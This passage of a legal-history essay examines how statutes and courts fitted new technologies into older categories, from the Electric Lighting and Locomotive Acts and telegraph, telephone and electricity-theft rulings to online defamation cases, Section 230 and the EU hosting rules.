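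Kennedy and Delargy also give weight to the death of Sir William Siemens in November 1883, when he had just completed a water-powered electric railway in Ireland. His brother Werner, in Berlin, then took control of the London firm and limited it largely to telegraph cables. Britain may plausibly have lost some expertise as a result, but nobody can know what William would have built or whether investors would have backed him.

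Their most interesting case is Liverpool, where two engineers founded a supply company in January 1883. They ran its cables over roofs rather than through the streets, so the Act did not apply. The business grew every year from 1887, and in 1896 the city bought it for £405,000, which gave investors an average return of 9.3 per cent a year. Gordon overlooked this company when he named Eastbourne, Brighton and the Grosvenor Gallery in London as the only central power stations in the kingdom in 1886.

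Liverpool shows that a determined company could work around the Act, but not that the Act's terms were acceptable. When the company applied for official powers after the 1888 reform, it agreed to a sale as a going concern. Kennedy and Delargy calculate that investors in 14 companies that local authorities bought earned an average of 11.1 per cent a year. That figure leaves out companies bought in liquidation and cannot include companies that the Act deterred people from founding. Their data also contain good evidence against the Act. Supply companies began selling shares to the public again in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to change the Act, and many of their founders had been waiting for that change.

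Cheap gas may also have held back electric lighting in Britain. Shiman (1993), in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, reports that in the early 1880s a thousand cubic feet of gas cost about 79 cents from London's largest company and $2.25 in New York. Many British towns tested electric street lamps in 1882, found them more expensive than gas and switched back. In Chelsea, the bid for electric lighting was double the gas bill.

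But electric light often cost more than gas in America too, and most cities there paid the difference to have brighter streets. The United States had almost 2,000 central power stations by 1891, while Britain had 25 in 1889, by one count. Shiman therefore thinks price was only part of the explanation, along with the Act and British councils' preoccupation with cost.

Kennedy and Delargy's evidence is strong on how much money companies raised and when, because it comes from stock exchange records that investors used at the time. It is weaker on how much each cause contributed to the delay, which those records cannot measure. A weaker version of the traditional claim still holds: the Act made a bad situation worse and probably prolonged it.

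The 21-year term lasted only six years, but the idea behind it still shaped the industry when Parliament nationalised electricity supply in 1947. That idea was that electricity was a local monopoly like gas and that the public should be able to take it over.

### Road locomotives and the man on foot

In the 1860s, a road locomotive was usually a traction engine, a steam engine on wheels that pulled threshing machines and other heavy loads. It weighed several tons, wore out the road and frightened horses. Parliament first allowed these engines a fair speed, then tightened the rules sharply.

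| Act | Speed limit in the country | Speed limit in towns | Crew and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph | 5 mph | At least two people |
| 1865 | 4 mph | 2 mph | At least three people, one walking 60 yards ahead with a red flag |
| 1878 | 4 mph | 2 mph | At least three people, one walking 20 yards ahead; the Act no longer required a flag |
| 1896, for vehicles under three tons | 14 mph, cut to 12 by regulation | Same | Nobody walking ahead |

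The red flag is the best-remembered part of this law. The national requirement to carry one ended in 1878, not in 1896 as many people believe, but a man still had to walk ahead of the vehicle, which slowed cars just as much as when he carried a flag.

These strict rules made some sense for traction engines, which did most of their work at walking pace anyway, and they gave someone leading a nervous horse time to get out of the way. But the Acts defined locomotives too broadly, covering any driven by steam or other non-animal power, however light. In *Parkyns v Preist* (1881), a court held that this included a tricycle with a small steam engine, which therefore needed a crew of three. A broad reading had been sensible two years earlier in *Taylor v Goodwin*, where treating a bicycle as a "carriage" brought it under the law on furious driving.

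Parliament could have exempted light vehicles in 1865, much as it did in 1896. Legislators could not have foreseen the petrol car, which Karl Benz patented in Germany in 1886, but they could have known about lighter steam vehicles, because the Earl of Caithness had driven a small steam carriage through the Scottish Highlands in 1860. They were also used to sorting engines by weight, since the Act of 1861 had set weight limits.

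When imported cars reached Britain in the mid-1890s, the law made them almost useless. A ten-mile journey that would take 50 minutes at 12 mph took two and a half hours at the legal limit of 4 mph. Some owners ignored the law. In January 1896, magistrates in Kent fined Walter Arnold for driving through a village at about 8 mph, four times the 2 mph limit there.

France and Germany also had rules for drivers, but a car could obey them. From 1893, the Paris police allowed speeds of 12 kilometres an hour (about 7 mph) in the city and 20 (about 12 mph) in open country. Benz needed a permit from the authorities in Baden. In June 1895, Émile Levassor drove from Paris to Bordeaux and back, more than 700 miles, at an average of about 15 mph. Driving at that speed would have been illegal on any public road in Britain.

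### Did the Acts delay the British car industry?

The road locomotive laws almost certainly delayed the British car industry somewhat. Panhard and Peugeot were selling petrol cars in France from about 1891, while Britain had almost no car industry until 1896. Britain had enough engineers, since Coventry was full of bicycle makers, and several, including Humber and Rover, later turned to cars.

The delay was probably shorter than the dates of the Acts suggest. The 1865 law could not hold back petrol cars before anyone could make them, so it could have delayed that industry by five or six years at most. It may have done more damage to light steam carriages, which British engineers had been building since before 1861, though few had been built or sold even before the strict rules.

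Germany is the strongest counterexample to the view that the Acts were the main cause. It had the leading inventors and no national rule like the British one, yet Benz found many of his early customers in France. By 1913, British firms were making roughly 34,000 motor vehicles a year, compared with about 45,000 in France and about 20,000 in Germany. French makers had good main roads and rich buyers in Paris, which would have given them an advantage even if Parliament had exempted light cars from the start.

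### Before and after

Comparing the years before and after a law works best when little else changes. In August 1882, the Act and the Brush dividend came within weeks of each other, so either could have caused the collapse in investment that followed. In 1888, Parliament lengthened the companies' term but also gave towns more power to refuse them. The technology had also changed. One peer told the Lords that an electrician who would have hesitated in 1882 to supply a house a mile away would now undertake to supply one 30 miles away. That was optimistic, but power stations could reach more customers than before, and investors would have noticed this under any law.

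People also act before a law changes if they expect it to. Electricity companies sold shares in 1887 because they expected the reform of 1888. Harry Lawson founded the Daimler Motor Company in January 1896, ten months before the new rules for cars took effect. A count of companies before and after each Act would wrongly attribute these firms to the old law. Their timing is better evidence than the count because it suggests that the founders saw the old law as an obstacle. Lawson also promoted overvalued shares, so some of the boom after the 1896 Act was speculation and doesn't show how many cars the old law had kept off the road.

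## Court rulings: telegraph, telephone and electricity fitted to older categories

Court rulings are easier to compare than the effects of statutes, because judges give reasons and several courts sometimes faced the same classification question. As the electrical industries spread, courts had to decide whether a telegraph company was a common carrier, whether a telephone was a telegraph, and whether taking electricity without permission was theft.

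### One telegram and three rulings

On 7 October 1856 a creditor named Parks, in Mokelumne Hill, California, learned by telegraph that Gillingham & Co. had failed. His agent in Stockton wanted to know how much the firm owed him. At about seven that evening Parks paid the telegraph company to send a reply at once. In it he gave the debt as $1,800 and told the agent to "attach if you can find property", meaning to get a court order to seize the firm's goods. An accident stopped the message from going out, and nobody told Parks until nine the next morning. The message reached the agent at about noon. By the time his writ reached the sheriff at six, other creditors had seized everything.

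Parks sued, and the case produced three conflicting rulings, which helps explain why modern summaries of it disagree. The first, in the California District Court's *Parks v. Alta Telegraph Co*, came in July 1857, when the company argued that Parks had no claim even if his facts were true. Judge Monson could find no reported case on the point, so he turned to a book of telegraph managers' answers to a questionnaire. In it, a Liverpool manager described a Paisley manufacturer who had asked his London agent to return some printed "squares". The message arrived with "scarfs" instead, and the goods were two days late. A court refused the manufacturer £12 in damages because he had accepted a condition that the company was not liable for mistakes.

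Monson inferred that without this condition the company would have had to pay. He ruled that telegraph companies were common carriers of messages, subject to "most, if not all" of the law on carriers. He reasoned that they served the public for high pay, that customers had to trust them, and that their bad faith would be hard to detect. He added that the common law had treated a private postmaster like any other carrier.

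Judge Botts, who decided *Parks v. Alta Telegraph Co* in the Sacramento District Court after the trial in February 1858, took nearly the opposite view. He reasoned that a message has no market value, so a person who contracts to deliver one cannot be its insurer. He thought the company's negligence had probably cost Parks the whole debt, but he would not award it because establishing the loss required too many guesses. Creditors seized property after Parks's agent could have acted, but it brought in only $2,000. A sharp-eyed creditor had found it after others had missed it, and nobody could know whether the agent would have found it too. Botts also feared that few people would invest in telegraphs if a mistake over the single word "attach" could ruin a company.

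The California Supreme Court ruled for Parks on appeal in July 1859, in *Parks v. Alta Cal. Tel. Co*. Justice Baldwin wrote that the law of telegraph companies consisted of "old rules applied to new circumstances", and that carrying a message along a wire was the same kind of contract as carrying goods along a route. Most of his opinion is about damages. Baldwin thought a court could work out Parks's loss, as courts do when a lawyer fails to sue in time and other creditors take the debtor's property. It could ask whether the agent was in Stockton, whether he could have found an attorney and given security, and when the sheriff would have had the writ.

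Calling the company a carrier made little difference to the result, because the trial court had found gross neglect and Parks had a good claim even if the company owed him only ordinary care. Baldwin did not have to decide whether a company must pay for losing a message through no fault of its own, which is the harshest part of a carrier's liability.

In 1871 New York's highest court decided *Breese v. United States Telegraph Co*, which concerned a garbled message. A man named Cuyler had written it on the company's printed form, which excluded liability for errors unless the sender had the message repeated. The judge called it "not very important" whether telegraph companies were common carriers. They might be carriers in the sense that they had to serve everyone, he wrote, but no decision of any weight made them insurers. They owed their customers care, and could limit their liability for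 mistakes by reasonable rules that the sender knew about, but not for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Cuyler had kept the forms for some time, so the court presumed that he had read them. It would not have presumed this if he had first seen the form while writing the message and the operator had known that he hadn't read it.

The New York judge added that the company would have won even as a common carrier, because New York also let carriers limit their liability by contract. *Parks* and *Breese* are therefore compatible despite their different labels, since the same side would have won each case under the other court's label.

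### Did the courts ask the wrong question?

Mandel argues in *Guideline I* (2007) that both courts should have asked why carriers were strictly liable and whether that reason applied to telegraphs. Instead, they compared what a telegraph company does with what a carrier does and decided their cases by the label. One reason for strict liability may have been to place the loss on whoever could most cheaply prevent it. Telegraph customers could protect themselves cheaply by paying to have the message sent back and checking it for mistakes.

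In the English case *McAndrew* (1855), which Scott and Jarnagin reprint, the court found it reasonable for a telegraph company to limit its liability for messages the sender had not paid to have repeated. Repeating a 2s 6d telegram cost another 1s 3d, half the usual price. The senders had not paid this, a clerk misread "Hull" as "Southampton", and their ship went to the wrong port. Their barrister also objected to the company's offer of insurance, since nobody could calculate in advance what a mistake might cost. The Chief Justice asked him whether Parliament had meant the company to risk £100,000 for 2s 6d.

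Mandel's principle is good, but the criticism is unfair to these two courts. The New York judge said outright that the label hardly mattered. In the first *Parks* ruling, Monson did consider reasons for treating carriers strictly, such as trust and the difficulty of detecting bad faith. Repeating a message is also less useful when it never leaves the office, as in *Parks*. In *Birney* (1862), a Maryland court refused to apply the usual condition when the company's agent had forgotten to send an order to sell shares.

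A New York court examined the carrier rule more closely in *De Rutte*, which Parsons quotes in *The Law of Contracts*. The court gave two standard reasons for holding carriers strictly liable. Strict liability prevents fraud and collusion, and owners who have handed over their goods usually cannot show what happened to them. The court thought these reasons applied less strongly to telegraphs. It seems right about fraud, since a dishonest carter can sell a parcel and report it lost, while most telegrams are worth nothing to a thief. Its view is less convincing about proof, because a sender knew no more than a shipper about what had gone wrong along the way.

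There was also disagreement about how much control telegraph companies had over transmission. The *Birney* court thought a carrier could watch over his goods, while a telegraph company could not see what was happening along its wires. Scientific American's *Decision in a Telegraphic Case* argued that the company's staff controlled the whole process and that competent operators could not possibly substitute one word for another. Both were partly right, because storms could bring down a line without anyone being at fault, but garbled words were often the operator's doing. *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams* describes a New York customer who ordered "two hand bouquets" from a Philadelphia florist. The operator read "hand" as "hund" and added "red", turning the order into two hundred bouquets. The florist bought a large quantity of expensive flowers, which the customer refused to take.

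In the florist's case, *Dryburg* (1860), the framing did affect who won. The florist had no contract with the telegraph company, but the Pennsylvania court held that the company's duties came partly from its public employment, like a carrier's, and made it pay him. English judges rejected this reasoning. In *Playford* (1869), as quoted by Parsons, the Court of Queen's Bench held that the duty of care arose "entirely out of the contract" and denied that sending a telegram was analogous to consigning goods. On that view, a recipient who had no contract with the company could not sue it for carelessness over a garbled telegram.

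Parsons knew of no case except *Parks* that had expressly held telegraph companies to be common carriers. Most American courts required the companies to take care but did not make them insurers. The *California Civil Code* (2009) still had an article headed "Common Carriers Of Messages". Under one of its rules, a telegraph office with a backlog must send government business first, then messages for newspapers, then news of sickness or death.

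### Telegrams about illness and death

Telegrams about sickness and death led to a much larger group of cases. In February 1887 William Reese of Indiana telegraphed his wife's brother, fifteen miles away, that she was not expected to live. Western Union took more than twenty days to deliver the message, and she died long before it arrived. Reese sued for his anguish at her brother's absence. The common law did not normally award damages for mental pain without physical injury, but in 1890 the Indiana Supreme Court held that he could claim, because the company had failed in its duty "as a servant of the public".

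For *Telegraph Torts*, Atkinson (2023) searched reported decisions, found more than 800 cases from 1881 to 1944, and studied 100 of them. She chose the cases that treatises cited most often and added others to cover more places and dates, so the sample is not random. Most of the 100 were decisions of state supreme courts, so claims that people settled or did not appeal are largely missing.

Courts split almost evenly on claims against telegraph companies for hurt feelings. In *What the Telegraph Can Teach Us About the Moral Economy*, Atkinson writes that eleven states allowed such claims by 1924 and fourteen refused them, though the accompanying list names twelve on each side and puts Virginia somewhere between. Courts in rural states of the South and Midwest were the most willing to allow them. Atkinson attributes this partly to people in small towns knowing the operator personally. Some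 operators worked from their own houses, and some sat with a family after delivering bad news. Judges in these states compared the company to a household servant, and its contract with a customer to a promise of marriage, one of the few contracts for which courts already allowed damages for hurt feelings.

These analogies are unusual, but they concern what families relied on the telegraph for, which the comparison with parcels left out. Atkinson found that even judges who refused the claims mostly agreed that a telegraph company had a special duty to families in a crisis. The judges disagreed about whether a court could create a new kind of damages or should leave that to the legislature, and several legislatures then created them.

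Indiana's courts gave up this framing in 1901, eleven years after Reese's case. Several courts later held that federal law displaced state rules for telegrams that crossed state lines, and the telegraph claims ended when the telephone replaced the telegraph. But in 2003 the Wyoming Supreme Court cited the telegraph cases when it allowed a claim for emotional distress over babies switched at birth.

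### A telephone as a telegraph

An Act of 1869 gave the Postmaster General the exclusive right to transmit telegrams in Britain. Its definition of a telegraph covered any apparatus for sending messages "by means of electric signals". Two companies, one using Alexander Graham Bell's telephone and the other Thomas Edison's, opened exchanges in London in August and September 1879. Later that year the Post Office argued that telephony was a form of telegraphy and so fell within its monopoly.

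Some of the leading physicists disagreed that a telephone was a telegraph. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, had once given the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* a very general definition of a telegraph. In *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, he swore that he had never meant it to include a telephone, and that neither Bell's instrument nor Edison's could correctly be called a telegraph. An affidavit in the name of the physicist Stokes also treated the telephone as something new. The telegraph broke and restored a current to produce a series of clicks, while the telephone carried a voice by an entirely different process.

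In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, decided for the Post Office on 20 December 1880, the court held that a telephone conversation was a "message", or at least a "communication", and therefore a telegram. Mr Justice Stephen accepted that Parliament had not been thinking of telephones, but held that it had used words wide enough to cover future discoveries. An earlier Act, passed in 1863, had given telegraph companies powers to open streets, lay wires and put up posts. He said it would be absurd if those powers depended on how a company used its wires to send information.

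Stephen's argument is strong on the use of streets, because a telephone wire needs the same trenches and poles as a telegraph wire. It is a weaker reason for the state to control telephones. The Post Office could argue that telephones would take business from the telegraphs it had bought, but the companies could equally argue that Parliament had never considered who should run a telephone service. The wording of the Acts let the court avoid that question. The blog post *classifying communications services* calls the judgment reasonable and blames Parliament, since nobody in 1869 could have had a reason for a monopoly on telephones in particular.

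After the 1880 ruling, companies needed a Post Office licence to run a telephone exchange. The ruling also affected other inventions. Hansard records that in 1888 the makers of a "writing telegraph" were asking for Crown licences. In 1898 an MP asked whether any court had called a telephone a telegraph for purposes other than the telegraph monopoly. According to Hansard, the minister quoted the 1880 judgment and called its wording "very wide".

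By 1894 mergers had left Britain with a single telephone company. By then the government had decided to buy the trunk lines between towns, and it nationalised most of the rest in 1912. Historians have often blamed the Post Office and the Treasury for the telephone's slow spread in these years. Kay (2014), in *Inventing telephone usage*, thinks they give too much weight to official policy and too little to what people wanted. Many businesses used private lines that connected two points without an exchange, and others found telegrams and the post good enough. In 1882 the columnist Phebe Lankester was impressed to hear a friend laugh from across London, but she disliked the idea that she could be summoned by anyone with a wire.

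Kay also argues that telephone users and non-users did much to bring about the purchase of the trunk lines. If so, the ruling gave the government power over telephones without determining how it would use that power. A different judgment would not necessarily have kept the telephone in private hands, because Parliament could have passed another Act.

The Court of Appeal was still applying the judgment in 2002, when it decided that a cloned human embryo was an "embryo" under an Act that described embryos as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Thomson and his colleagues understood the telephone better than the judges did, but the judges were deciding what Parliament had covered, which is a different question. Wide definitions do not always work so well, as the case of the steam tricycle under the Locomotive Acts shows.

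### Stealing electricity

The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 made stealing electricity a crime in Britain, so British courts did not have to decide whether electricity was a thing. German courts had to decide this because section 242 of the German criminal code defined theft as taking another person's movable thing. The *Encyklopädie der Rechtswissenschaft* (1904), a legal encyclopaedia, explains that a thing had to take up space but could be solid, liquid or gas. Burning someone else's gas was therefore theft, while using their steam power or water power was not, because these were forces.

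In 1896 and 1899, the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest criminal court, held that electricity was not a thing and that taking it was not theft. Physicists had not settled what electricity was, and J. J. Thomson identified the electron only in 1897. The judges were also cautious because the criminal code allowed punishment only for acts that a statute had already made criminal, and they would not stretch the word "thing" to cover a case that merely resembled theft. An encyclopaedia still described the nature of electricity in 1904 as an open question for natural science to answer first.

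The legislature acted quickly. According to the Reichstag's index entry *Elektrizität*, members discussed the subject in February and April 1899, and a bill had its first reading on 27 February 1900. It went to a committee of fourteen, passed on 23 March and became law on 9 April, six weeks after the first reading. The *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900) did not use the word "thing". It punished people who took someone else's "electrical work" from an installation, intending to keep it unlawfully, through a conductor not meant for drawing current in the ordinary way.

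This wording covered secret wires but seems to have left out someone who drew current through the normal wires and tampered with the meter. In 1908 the Reichstag adopted a resolution asking for a change in the Act to protect electrical energy more effectively, which may or may not have been a response to this gap.

Courts elsewhere found that existing theft law was enough, as the Philippine Supreme Court did in *United States v. Ignacio Carlos* (1911). The electricity company suspected the owner of a house in Manila of stealing current and put a second meter on a pole outside. Over almost a year, the outside meter recorded 2,500 kilowatt-hours and the inside meter only 223. A police officer then found a "jumper", a device for diverting current around a meter, in a cabinet near the inside meter.

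Carlos argued that only physical objects could be stolen. The court replied that the test was whether someone other than the owner could appropriate the thing. It relied on Spanish, English and American rulings that gas could be stolen, and reasoned that electricity, like gas, was bought and sold as merchandise. The court knew that electricians no longer regarded electricity as a fluid, but thought it enough that its effects, like those of gas, "may be seen and felt". Justice Moreland dissented, partly because no officer of the company had testified that the electricity was taken without the company's consent.

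French and Dutch judges reached the same result in 1912 and 1921. The Dutch defendant was a dentist in The Hague who had stopped his meter with a knitting needle.

| Place and date | Who decided | Was taking electricity a crime? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1882 | Parliament | Yes, as larceny | The Act expressly covered it |
| Germany, 1896 and 1899 | Reichsgericht | Not theft | Electricity was not a physical thing |
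| Germany, 1900 | Reichstag | Yes, as a separate offence | The Act expressly covered it |
| Philippines, 1911 | Supreme Court | Yes, as theft | Someone other than the owner could appropriate it |
| France, 1912 | Cour de cassation | Yes, as theft | It passed from the supplier's possession to the customer's |
| Netherlands, 1921 | Hoge Raad | Yes, as theft | It had value, and people could control and transfer it |

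### Who understood electricity better?

The German judges have the better case on the physics. A gas lamp burns gas, but an electric lamp does not use up the charge that flows through it. The customer takes energy, which makes electricity more like the water power that turns a mill than like gas. The Manila prosecutor used the wrong unit in accusing Carlos of stealing 2,273 "kilowatts", and the Supreme Court repeated the mistake with a slightly different figure. A kilowatt measures how fast someone is using energy, and the amount taken should have been given in kilowatt-hours.

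But the Manila company had lost electricity worth 865 pesos whether or not electricity was a substance. To decide whether this was theft, the Philippine, French and Dutch courts were right to ask whether a person could take electricity from its owner and whether it had value. *Recht und Elektrizität* (Hövermann, 2018) uses the German dispute to examine how lawyers bring scientific knowledge into law and how far law is independent of other disciplines. The encyclopaedia's answer gave up too much of that independence, because physics could not determine which losses the criminal law should punish.

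The refusal to punish by analogy is a much better defence of the German rulings. If judges can extend a crime to whatever resembles it, people cannot know in advance what the law forbids. The choice of offence could also make a severe difference to the punishment. In an earlier Manila case, a shopkeeper, Genato, was fined 200 pesos under a city ordinance for using a jumper to slow his meter. Carlos, whom the court convicted of theft, was sentenced to more than a year and eight months. He must have known that he was cheating the company, but he had less reason to know that it would count as theft.

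This restraint did Germany little harm because the Reichstag passed a new law the year after the second ruling. If the Reichstag had taken as long as Parliament took to correct the Locomotive Acts, electricity companies would have had a much stronger complaint. The German judges understood the technology and the limits on their own power better than the other courts did, but they had a weaker grasp of what was at stake for the companies.

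Both approaches have lasted, so durability does not show which side reasoned better. The German correction came within four years of the first ruling, but German law still treats taking electricity as a separate offence, as does English law. The Dutch approach has spread well beyond electricity. In 2012 the Hoge Raad held that virtual objects in an online game could be stolen, in a case where two boys had forced another player to hand over an amulet and a mask.

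## Court rulings and a quick statute: who answers for what users post online

People sued the online services of the early 1990s over the content of users' messages, whereas telegraph companies had usually been sued for garbling a message or delivering it late. Someone who posted a lie under a false name could be impossible to find, so the victim had good reason to sue the service that displayed it. American judges had to decide which older kind of business an online service resembled.

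### Publisher, distributor or carrier

Defamation is a false statement that harms someone's reputation. American law treated businesses that passed on other people's defamatory statements in three ways. A publisher, such as a newspaper, was as responsible as if it had written the words itself, although the victim had to prove that the publisher had at least been careless. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. A telephone company, as a common carrier, was hardly ever liable. In 1974 New York's highest court dismissed a claim against a telephone company whose customer had used its equipment to play defamatory recordings to callers, even though the victim had complained to the company.

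The law distinguishes publishers from distributors by how much each can reasonably check. An editor reads everything before printing it, but a bookseller cannot read the whole stock. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for having obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that under such a law booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would have less to read.

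### CompuServe as a library

*Software & Internet Law*, a set of law-school readings, reprints much of the first two important judgments. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the defendant sold access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. CompuServe had hired another company to run its Journalism Forum. Under a contract with that company, a third firm supplied a daily newsletter called Rumorville and accepted full responsibility for its contents. It loaded each issue directly onto CompuServe's computers, where approved subscribers could read it at once. CompuServe had no chance to read the issues first and took no share of the newsletter's fees.

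In April 1990 Rumorville allegedly called its rival Skuttlebut a "new start-up scam", suggested that people there had gained access to Rumorville's stories "through some back door", and claimed that a former employer had "bounced" one of Skuttlebut's developers, Robert Blanchard. Blanchard and his company, Cubby, sued.

Judge Peter Leisure decided for CompuServe without a trial. He called its service an electronic, for-profit library and found that, like a newsstand, it could not check every publication it carried. He therefore treated it as a distributor, liable only if it knew or should have known about the statements, and Cubby had no evidence that it did. This was an analogy of function, because Leisure compared what each business could check and what readers would lose if the law made it check everything.

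Lawyers who knew the technology approved of the ruling. In *The CompuServe Case* (1992), a commentary from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mike Godwin wrote that nobody would expect a service to read every message before it appeared. He made an exception for Prodigy, a rival known for screening messages. In another article, he wrote that the court had a good understanding of what online services needed. That seems right, but he overstated the protection when he wrote that CompuServe would be liable only if it had "actual knowledge", because Leisure's test also covered a service that had reason to know.

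### Prodigy as a newspaper

Prodigy had at least two million subscribers and advertised itself as a family service. In the press, one of its executives had compared its standards to those of a responsible newspaper. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of fraud in a share offering. According to the New Jersey Law Journal's *Online on Trial* (1995), Stratton sued Prodigy for $200 million.

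In May 1995 Judge Stuart Ain ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, although the company argued that it could not read all of the 60,000 messages its users posted each day. Prodigy had told the public that it controlled what appeared on its boards, and it did so with a program that screened messages for offensive language and "Board Leaders" who enforced written guidelines and could delete messages. Under his contract, the Money Talk leader was not Prodigy's agent, but Ain held that he was because of how closely the company supervised him.

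The comparison with a newspaper was weak because Prodigy's checks were designed to find swearing and insults, not false claims about a share offering. Prodigy could perhaps have had every message read. At 30 seconds each, 60,000 messages take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. But nobody can decide in 30 seconds whether a share offering is fraudulent, so a cautious reviewer would have deleted the accusation. That could have deprived investors of a useful warning, since Porush pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999.

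Ain's ruling was also less severe than later accounts suggest. A federal appeals court wrote in 1997 that he had held Prodigy to strict liability. But the MediaLawLetter (1995), a newsletter for media lawyers, reported that a trial would still have to determine whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care. The two sides settled that autumn, before any trial. RCFP, a press-freedom group, reports that Stratton agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, but Ain refused to withdraw it.

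### Why moderation became a risk

After these two rulings, a service that deleted nothing could expect the law to treat it as a library. If it deleted obscene posts, it risked being treated as a newspaper and held liable for the libels it missed. An earlier court had dismissed claims against local television stations that carried a CBS report on apple growers, even though the stations had three hours to watch the report before broadcasting it and a contractual right to censor it. Ain distinguished that case because the stations had not used their right to censor, whereas Prodigy had used its power to remove posts.

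Ain expected this objection and answered that customers would pay more for a controlled service, and that the extra income would make up for the extra liability. That reasoning works for risks a company can estimate, but hardly for a $200 million claim over a few anonymous messages. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that under the CompuServe ruling even a service that left its boards alone could be liable for any post someone had complained about, so it would have to investigate each complaint quickly or delete the post.

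Another New York judge had just shown how a court could treat a company as a newsagent for some purposes and not others, rather than give the whole company a single label. The online service Delphi had used a photograph of the radio host Howard Stern to advertise a discussion of his campaign for governor, and Stern sued. Goldman, in *Stern v. Delphi*, praises the judge for asking whether part of the service distributed news and whether the advertisement related to that part.

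Judges might eventually have solved the moderation problem themselves. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court compared Prodigy's email service to a telephone company. Applying ordinary defamation law, it also held that Prodigy's ability to exclude some bulletin-board messages did not by itself make the company their publisher. But the decision came four and a half years after Ain's ruling and covered only New York.

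### Section 230

Congress was much faster. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden proposed a remedy that the House adopted in August 1995, ten weeks after Ain's ruling. It became law in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

Section 230's main rule is that the law may not treat an online service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A second rule protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Anyone who helps create or develop information remains responsible for it. The statute does not affect federal criminal law or copyright, and Congress added exceptions for sex trafficking in 2018.

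Congress wanted services to feel free to moderate and the internet to grow with little regulation. These aims are compatible when a company like Prodigy tries to keep harmful posts off its boards and misses one, but they conflict when a company learns about a harmful post and does nothing.

That was the complaint in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who lived in Seattle and had nothing to do with the post. Zeran called AOL that day and an employee promised to remove it, but more posts followed. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer in Oklahoma City then read the first message on air and urged listeners to call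 him.

Zeran argued that Congress had protected services only from being treated as publishers, and that AOL could still be liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that distributors are a kind of publisher because defamation law makes nobody liable without publication. It also thought liability after notice would give anyone an easy way to suppress speech they disliked, because a service that received thousands of complaints would find it safer to delete the posts than to investigate.

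The first argument could be right, but it doesn't have to be. Congress was responding to a judgment that had called Prodigy "a publisher rather than a distributor", so it could easily have meant "publisher" in that narrower sense. The court's practical argument was better, but the ruling left Zeran with little recourse. He said AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify who had posted the messages.

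A case the next year showed how far this protection went. AOL was paying the gossip writer Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his reports, one of which falsely accused a White House aide of beating his wife. AOL had the right to remove what Drudge wrote but still escaped liability. The judge made clear that he would have decided differently without Section 230. Congress had offered the protection to encourage moderation, but services received it whether or not they moderated.

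### The European rule

Britain soon had a case much like Zeran's. In January 1997 someone posted a message forged in the name of the physicist Laurence Godfrey to a discussion group that the provider Demon Internet carried. Godfrey asked Demon to remove it, but Demon left it up for about ten days until it expired. In 1999 the High Court held that Demon had no defence for the period after his complaint, and the company later paid him £15,000 in damages.

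The European Union made notice the general test for liability in its Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000. A company that stores material for users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it finds out and fails to act quickly. Governments may not require it to monitor everything it stores. Companies that merely transmit data have stronger protection, so the directive treats them more like carriers and treats companies that store data more like distributors. Unlike Section 230, the directive also covers copyright.

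| Rule | If the service does not know about a libel | If the victim complains and the service does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher (Prodigy, 1995) | Can be liable if careless | Can be liable if careless |
| Distributor (CompuServe, 1991) | Not liable unless it had reason to know | Can be liable |
| Section 230 after *Zeran* | Not liable | Not liable |
| European hosting rule (2000) | Normally not liable | Can be liable |

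The American judges had reason to worry that providers would respond to complaints by removing lawful material. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom put a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, on websites with ten internet providers. It then sent each provider a copyright complaint from an invented society, and seven removed the text. Ten providers make a small test, but the seven did what the *Zeran* court had predicted. The European rule does more for someone in Zeran's position, but it also leads providers to remove some lawful material.

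It also left some uncertainty about moderation, because European courts denied the protection to hosts that took too active a role. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the notice rule but made clear that a host does not lose protection merely by looking for illegal content in good faith, which settled the Prodigy problem in Europe 26 years after Congress had done so. The Act also regulates ranking directly, by requiring services with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks of their recommendation systems and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user.

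### Print or broadcasting

Another part of the Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to children or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court had to decide how much protection the Constitution gave online speech. Print had almost complete protection. Broadcasters had less because frequencies were scarce, the government had long regulated broadcasting, and programmes reached people at home without warning. In 1978 the Court had allowed the government to penalise a radio station for broadcasting a comedian's swearing in the afternoon.

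The justices in effect treated the internet like print, and they had unusually good evidence for doing so. The trial court in Philadelphia had made 410 findings of fact, 356 of which the two sides had agreed on in advance. The findings explained how email, discussion groups and websites worked. Users rarely came across sexual material by accident, because they normally had to take several deliberate steps and often saw a warning first. The internet had nothing like the shortage of broadcast frequencies, because anyone with a telephone line could address the public. Most websites also had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so the law would have silenced a great deal of speech between adults.

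These findings let the Court test whether the reasons for the broadcasting rules applied to the internet, instead of asking whether a computer screen resembled a television. It struck down most of the indecency provisions 16 months after they became law and left Section 230 in place. The decision still protects online speech, but some of the facts behind it have changed. Videos now start playing without a search, and age checks are cheaper. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and noted how much the internet had changed.

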